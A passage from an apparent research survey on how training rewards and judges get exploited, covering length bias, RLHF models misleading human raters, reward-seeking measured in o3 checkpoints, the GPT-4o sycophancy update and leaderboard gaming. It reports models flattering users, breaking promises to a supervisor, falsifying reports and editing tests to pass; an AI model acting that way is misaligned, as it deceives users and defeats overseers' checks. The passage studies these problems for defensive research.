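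They then re-tested two published repairs using best-of-n selection. One fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n selection and training compare answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models all scored shorter ones higher after the repair, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher after the repair, and the accuracy of the answers one model selected fell by 3.6 points. The other repair, Fein and colleagues' removal of a direction from the activations, still improved results for four of the five reward models.

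Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published papers on such repairs, and none reported enough to show that a repair had succeeded without substitution. Five of the repairs, including the two re-tested ones, lowered true quality in at least one setting. Of the other 25 papers, 12 found that the quality of a policy's outputs improved but did not report what happened to the other cues, and 13 did not measure the change in that quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of a policy's outputs, which is what changed in the Llama experiment. The survey does not show that these repairs failed, and some may well have worked.

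### When people judge the trained policy

Developers can easily measure quality on trivia questions with known answers. For many other tasks they would have to ask people to judge the answers, and training a model on human feedback can make people worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether a model's answers to questions and programming tasks were correct, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. On question answering, where random guessing would be right half the time, the evaluators' accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5% when the training used a reward built for the task, and from 59.2% to 51.8% when it used a general-purpose reward.

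RLHF made the models' wrong outputs more convincing without making the models better at the tasks, and people approved more of those wrong outputs. On question answering, people marked more wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. On programming, they were more cautious, and most of the increase came from wrong programs they approved with 75% confidence.

A policy trained on a reward for true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, so optimization alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect arose because the training reward differed from correctness, which let the policy increase its reward by persuading people.

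Mahmoud and colleagues' later experiment with a weak judge and Liang and colleagues' with a shopping assistant found similar problems without human raters in the training loop. In both, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a signal closer to actual quality reduced the problem. Wen and colleagues' 2024 figures are specific to their models, tasks and raters, so they are a poor guide to how often current models mislead people.

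### When a more accurate judge is a worse teacher

Stories have no correct answer to grade against, and hiring people to compare thousands of them throughout training would be slow. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, instead used a large model as the reference evaluator. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices.

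Some of these judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often at every size, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked them.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training made stories like the winner more likely. The reference evaluator compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings like those in chess. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by a verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating. Across all eight, its average lead was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Three of the eight gaps were too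 small to distinguish from zero.

Comparing stages of a single judge's training is cleaner, because the format and training method stay the same. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

How long the policy trains also matters. One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. Another policy, trained for just as long with an untrained version of the same judge model, finished at 542, although the untrained judge agreed with the reference evaluator on only 60% of the fixed pairs, compared with 83% for the trained judge. If the developer had stopped training at the peak, the trained judge would have been a much better choice.

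Judge accuracy still matters. In both formats, training a judge raised the peak rating of the policy trained against it, and larger judges usually produced better policies. A policy with 4 billion parameters reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of the same size and 1,719 with a verdict-only judge of 14 billion parameters.

It is less clear that the higher-rated stories were better. The reference evaluator was trained on human-written stories, so its 79% accuracy may not hold for text that a policy has optimized. It also gives only verdicts, and may share preferences with the smaller verdict-only judges. In one setting, a policy trained by a verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line at the point in training where its rating was highest. Another Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies at their highest-rated points, and preferred the story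 from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge in 42, close to an even split.

The main result doesn't depend on whether the reference evaluator judges stories well. The smaller judges were trained only to reproduce its choices, and how well they did this on human-written stories didn't reliably predict how highly the reference evaluator would rate the policies they trained. The experiment doesn't show that writing out reasons makes a judge worse for training policies, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The verdict-only judges learned by imitating the correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning.

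### Following what the grader is believed to reward

The policies described so far exploited features of their outputs. A capable model may also learn that it is being graded and try to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The cue the model follows is then its own belief about what the grader rewards.

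Improving the feedback signal doesn't necessarily prevent this. As long as the grader rewards good work, a policy that aims to please the grader can behave identically to one that aims to do good work, and earn the same reward. Their behavior differs when the grader seems to reward something the user doesn't want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, gives an example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

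Prompts like that are an unreliable test, because a model may disbelieve the claim about the grader or recognize the test and adjust its behavior. So before testing the model, the researchers changed its beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, in which the claim was true. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never how an AI model behaved, so that the model would have no behavior to copy.

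Each measurement needs two copies of the same model. In one test, the first copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − share of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer them

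If both copies write comprehensions 70% of the time, the gap is zero, and 70% is just the model's usual rate. If the copies write them 90% and 20% of the time, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favor. A negative gap means the model's output favors users.

The opposing belief about users is essential because a model with only a belief about the grader might write more comprehensions to help the user. In early trials, the researchers implanted only one party's preference, and models assumed that other parties shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

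For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted the two shares to log-odds before subtracting. A habit that already appears 98% of the time can rise by only two percentage points, however strongly the model responds to the grader, and log-odds allow for this.

### The gap over a training run

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader's influence on three choices of coding style with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three comparisons. Gaps between pairs of the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.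 The growth was clear on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some of the more complex evaluations.

In another experiment, the documents put completing a task in conflict with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then found that it could finish its task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
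|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Most of its gap therefore comes from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty and then mostly kept the promise. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late one.

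A developer who tested the late checkpoint's honesty while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found it fairly trustworthy. Its reasoning might not have revealed that it was seeking reward, either. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

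A gap in the grader's favor means little unless the method can also detect when a model favors someone else. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other coding evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned toward the grader and that training had worked least well on this version. That may explain the result, but the method still failed to identify a known preference in some settings.

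They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

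The method can't determine why a model follows the grader. The gap could be the same whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to avoid being retrained. The measurement is also relative, because a model may give more weight to something the researchers didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

Differences between the invented documents could favor one party and distort the size of a single gap. They are less likely to explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that read the same documents. Later checkpoints might absorb documents better or reason for longer, but the researchers found that neither accounted for the growth. The evidence on growth still comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

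A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. If a new model shows no gap, it may not be seeking reward, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the implanted beliefs reliably affected behavior, and models sometimes recalled a belief when asked about it but not while working. More capable models might also notice an implanted belief and hide how they would otherwise act on it.

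## Observations of deployed chatbots, leaderboards and preference datasets

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users receives a far wider range of requests than any laboratory test, so behaviors too rare to show up in a test can become obvious. But companies usually change several things in a model at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a problem, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two cases in which training rewards changed ChatGPT in ways the company didn't intend.

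### A flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

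An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can do this. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.4 more reward than a flattering one, and three changes to the training each reduce that lead by 0.15. If the policy starts out writing both answers equally often, the formula for the optimum at β = 0.1 gives:

| Changes made | Lead of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
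| None | 0.40 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.25 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.10 | 27% |
| All three | −0.05 | 62% |

A developer who tested the changes one at a time would never see flattery in more than 8% of answers.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. Its results on standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reactions more weight than the testers' unease.

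The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A policy that had learned to earn approval would do well on the test whether or not its answers had improved. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits laboratory findings that people often rate approving replies higher and may notice bad advice only later.

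It remains unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed. In its account, OpenAI gives no weights for the different rewards and describes no training run without the new reward. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

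### The goblins

The second case was harmless, and OpenAI traced its cause much more precisely. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

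The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option told the model to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, it therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

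The instructions alone might have explained that difference. To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to search outputs from reinforcement learning. For each reward signal, the comparison was in essence

average reward of outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" − average reward of outputs without either word

with both groups of outputs written for the same task. Without that restriction, the comparison could mislead. A request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a request for a tax summary, and may earn higher or lower scores for unrelated reasons.

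The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. If the words had no effect on the scores, the expected figure would be about 50%.

Two answers to the same task differ in many ways, so these outputs were not counterfactual pairs. Answers that mention goblins may also have been more playful in general, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself added to the reward. Training would make the word more common whether the reward favored the word or the playfulness, but the distinction matters for fixing the problem, because a reward for playfulness could produce other verbal tics. OpenAI did find that the model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most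 of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. If a model's own outputs become examples for later training, a habit that one reward encouraged can persist after the reward is gone.

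OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex against mentioning them.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

The operators of a public leaderboard can estimate how much style affects the votes and adjust the rankings. They can't change what voters like, whereas OpenAI could remove a faulty reward. Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and then Arena), the best-known leaderboard, hides the models' names until people have voted.

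The Arena introduced such an adjustment, called style control, in August 2024. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, it adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + c × length difference + similar terms for headings, bold text and lists)

The length difference is the difference in token count divided by the total token count of both answers. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore count as very different (0.33), and answers of 500 and 520 as almost the same (0.02). The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. Ranking the models by strength alone shows how they would compare if their styles were equal.

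Suppose model A writes short answers and model B usually writes long ones. When their answers are equally long, A wins 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. When B's answer is three times as long, A wins 45%, a log-odds of −0.20. The length difference is then −0.5, so c is (0.41 + 0.20) / 0.5, or about 1.2. If B's answer is three times as long in 80% of comparisons and equally long in the rest, A wins 48% overall and ranks below B, but holding length equal puts A above B.

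A leaderboard pools votes on many models, which helps estimate the effect of length when two models rarely write answers of similar length. The pooled estimate assumes that a given difference in length affects votes equally for every model.

When Li and colleagues first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered much more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later reported coefficients of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. At those values, an increase of one unit on the normalized scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56% for length and to 51% for headings.

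That later analysis also added emojis and tone. Arena reports that, in the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They even lost to very negative answers, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

### The same adjustment for an AI judge

AlpacaEval replaces the voters with an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a baseline model's answers. The judge's preference for length made the results easy to manipulate. With GPT-4 Turbo as both the tested model and the baseline, the win rate was 22.9% when researchers asked the tested model to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

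Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predicted the judge's verdicts with

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + c × tanh(scaled length difference) + request term)

The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, extra length has little further effect. The request term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The adjusted win rate is the average predicted probability over all the requests, with the length term set to zero. Unlike the Arena's method, this one estimates c separately for each model.

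The adjustment narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It helped less for Claude 2.1, which still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, also from 2024, found that changing the requested length could still move another model's adjusted score from 23% to 29%. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

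The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues see this as consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for length. The adjustment also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the AI judge had favored length more than the Arena's voters did. The higher correlation doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is free of length bias, because the Arena did not yet adjust its own ranking for style.

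Adjusting for length can create a new way to cheat. A developer could make a model cut its answers short on requests it handles badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length, and setting the length term to zero would erase them. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large values of c, the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes losses to the model first.

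### When quality travels with style

Like the length corrections for reward models, these adjustments can discount real quality along with style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for this. They note that a worked explanation, for example, can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

In the example with models A and B, tripling the length of B's answer lowers A's log-odds of winning by about 0.61. If half of that drop comes from useful information in the longer answer, A's real lead is only 0.10, and it should win 53% of those comparisons rather than the raw 45% or the adjusted 60%. If all of the drop comes from useful information, the raw 45% is correct. The regression gives the same estimate in every case because it uses only the length and the vote.

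A style-controlled ranking is therefore best read more narrowly, as an estimate of which model people would choose if both wrote in the same style. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, which could separate some of these effects.

The right adjustment can also depend on the task. In August 2025 the Arena switched its web search leaderboard back to the standard Bradley–Terry model after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

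### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick. In the launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena. This was not the version people could download.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version ranked 32nd.

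Meta described the experimental model as a chat-optimized version, one of several it was trying out. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model "Experimental" on the Arena.

The news site The Decoder reported that style control lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth. Length and formatting therefore explain only part of its success. The later adjustment that included tone and emojis also lowered its rank. However, the two versions were different models, so some of the gap between them may have been a real difference in quality.

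In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the launch of Llama 4. The Arena let some developers test many variants and publish only the best score. This inflates the published score even if the variants are equally good. If each of 27 scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Developers can also use the tests to find the variant whose style voters like most.

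The Arena supplied developers with data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues trained models with varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. Increasing the Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. They see this as a sign that developers can fit their models to the Arena without improving them generally, although some of the gain could reflect real improvement, since the prompts are realistic. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

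### Current practice

Arena has since adopted stricter rules. Under its April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a public score shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, although Singh and colleagues recommended strictly limiting the number and publishing every score. It marks a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. These votes reduce the effect of luck on the score. They don't correct for a developer picking the variant for a tone that voters like, because later voters will probably like it too.

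Arena still uses style control and has found further biases to correct. In March 2026 it began turning some one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May it added a term to the regression for each bias. Voters may favor models from the same company because they have become used to the style, or because a model is better at continuing a conversation that a related model started.

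Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard, launched in 2025, that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

Arena has also started to measure user behavior. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether users download the resulting files or have to repeat a request. These signals can also be flawed. One originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September.

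### What preference datasets reward

Developers also train reward models on Arena votes and similar datasets, so it matters what those datasets reward. Earlier studies usually tested features researchers had chosen in advance, such as length. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to discover features from the data.

The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. For each dataset, a sparse autoencoder then split these differences into 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature after reading five examples, and the researchers kept only descriptions that also fitted new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. The table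 shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
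| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

People in most of the datasets preferred direct answers and structured formatting, but many of their other preferences conflicted. Arena voters voted against refusals, often choosing a toxic answer instead, while the paid raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Reddit users and Arena voters liked flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF's raters disliked them. Reddit users liked a critical stance, which Community Alignment's raters disliked. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found a preference for polite answers in two other datasets but not in Arena votes. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture may learn a compromise that suits none of the original groups.

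A dataset can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and varied in tone and in willingness to discuss a topic. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which the researchers had asked to reflect diverse values, so they varied more in content than in style. If a cue hardly varies within a dataset, finding no preference for it is weak evidence that raters don't care about it.

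### Agreement in preference data

The datasets also differ in how much they favor sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how much each answer agreed with the user's claims. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of HH-RLHF pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% for the Arena, and 15.8% and 14.3% for Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was preferred about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

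Much of this preference was reasonable, because it was often strongest where the user was right. But when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the preferred answer in the Arena data was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 2.3 points in the other direction in Community Alignment. How much raters favor inappropriate agreement evidently depends on who they are and what they have been asked to judge, so the Arena result doesn't show that human feedback in general teaches models to flatter. It does suggest that training on ordinary users' votes risks doing so, which fits OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update.

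### From a correlation to a repair

All of these results are correlations, and the one about sustainability is easy to misread. Community Alignment's raters tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability, probably because the mentions were irrelevant. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found answers that brought up sustainability in response to unrelated questions. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to mark down any mention of the environment, including in answers to people who asked about it.

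Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so their results provide little evidence about how much raters reward correctness.

The researchers tested one of their findings by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which voters had most clearly favored an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Training with 1,000 labels reversed raised the score to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the benchmark's other questions.

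Reversing such votes also changed the leaderboard. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Style control would have missed this problem, because the voters were responding to the content of the answers.

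## Comparing stated reasons with the reasons experts give

HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, includes expert annotators' written explanations of their choices. Researchers can check the reasons an AI judge states against these explanations. If a judge picks the same answer as the experts but mentions none of the features they cited, it may have guessed or followed an extrinsic cue.

### Matching two lists of reasons

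*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how well a judge model's stated reasons match those of experts. The researchers took 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, a quarter each from coding, science and technology, general conversation and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into single points, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates, which left three to seven points per comparison. The judge lists five reasons in order of importance, then gives its verdict. A second language model scores how well each reason matches an expert point, from 0 if the judge missed the point or mentioned it only vaguely to 1 for a full match.

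Each reason can match only one expert point. Otherwise a broad complaint such as "A is less accurate" could earn credit for several specific errors. Using the pairing with the highest total score,

rationale consistency = average over comparisons of (total score of matched pairs / number of expert points)

In one comparison, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit 100". The experts preferred answer B, although they noted that it leaves out the idea of playing in advance. They faulted answer A for never naming Tips, using hashtags and running over 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini both chose B. o3 checked the length and matched three of the experts' four points, missing only the one about hashtags, for a score of 75%. o3-mini matched none and scored 0%. It instead praised B for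 its emoji, its clear labels and the claim in its heading that the ads were under 100 characters.

Much also depends on how the experts read the prompt in this example. A's first ad has 119 characters, but its four ads together have only about 65 words. A judge that read "count limit 100" as a word limit would have a defensible reason for missing a point the experts made.

The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 40%. o3-mini's was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores, so the matching step seems reliable. The paper calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but its measurements don't show intent, and other researchers usually reserve the term for a model that hides its aims during training.

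### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The researchers then trained judges with

reward = verdict score × reason score

The verdict score is 1 if the judge picks the answer the experts preferred and 0 otherwise. The reason score is average precision, which depends on the order of the reasons as well as how many match expert points. For each reason that matches, a program calculates the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of expert points. For example, suppose there are four expert points and two judges each find three of them. If the first judge's matches are its first, second and fourth reasons, it scores (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. If the second judge's matches are its third, fourth and fifth reasons, it scores only (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36 because they come later in its list.

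The reward is the product of the two scores, so it is zero for a correct verdict with no matching reasons. The table shows the effect on rationale consistency. A different group of annotators wrote the reference reasons for creative writing.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 24% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21% | 17% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37% | 25% |

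Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, it fell below 1%.

The combined reward also improved verdicts. The larger of two judges averaged 84.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a test of difficult reasoning, compared with 80.3% after verdict-only training. The policy trained with this judge did clearly better on creative writing, but on the benchmark's other prompts it scored 21.2% against 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

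*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried the same kind of reward on two smaller judges and found no overall gain. Across seven benchmarks, one judge averaged 65.9% accuracy with either reward, and the other averaged 66.6% with the combined reward and 67.4% with verdicts alone. The policies trained with the combined reward were no better either. The comparison was uneven, though, because the combined reward needs human comments and could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. Roughly matching the verdict-only judges with a fifth of the data could count in its favor.

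Expert comments are expensive, so Li and colleagues trained a model on the comments they had to predict which points a good critique should cover, then used its predictions for the remaining pairs. This raised the two judges' averages to 69.2% and 70.3%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also extends a small set of human comments, using a model that predicts how well a critique would match them. Averaged over four AI judges, a policy trained with the resulting judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge and lost 39%. It also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead.

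### Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ask a yes-or-no question about each verdict: do the judge's reasons include the factor that decided the matter in the reference reasons? Their main measure is

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with unsound reasons / all correct verdicts

In one example, a user froze during a presentation and wants support. The judge correctly prefers the kinder of two answers, but the reason it gives is that the answer has a bulleted list. The reference reason is that the answer shows empathy.

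The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues used each model to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

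This result can't show that the unsound reasons caused the collapse, because the two reward models also differ in size and training. A better comparison starts with one model and changes only the reward. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B twice, giving a point for every correct verdict in one run and only if the reasons also matched the reference in the other.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Average score of its policy |
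|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B without further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The policy averaged 53.9 before training. Training it with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 57.6 when the reward model was supervised on verdicts alone, and to 59.7 when it was also supervised on reasons. On one test of instruction following, however, the policy scored 32.0 before training, 30.3 with the verdict-only reward model, and 26.9 with the one also supervised on reasons.

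Lai and colleagues also looked for a measure that predicts how good a policy a reward model will produce. The share of all HelpSteer3 comparisons with both a correct verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.95 with the policies' average scores, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. Much of that gap comes from RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but produced a policy that collapsed. For the other six reward models, the published figures give correlations of 0.90 for the combined measure and 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a much better predictor than the 0.37 correlation implies, though still weaker than the combined measure.

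### When a model writes the yardstick

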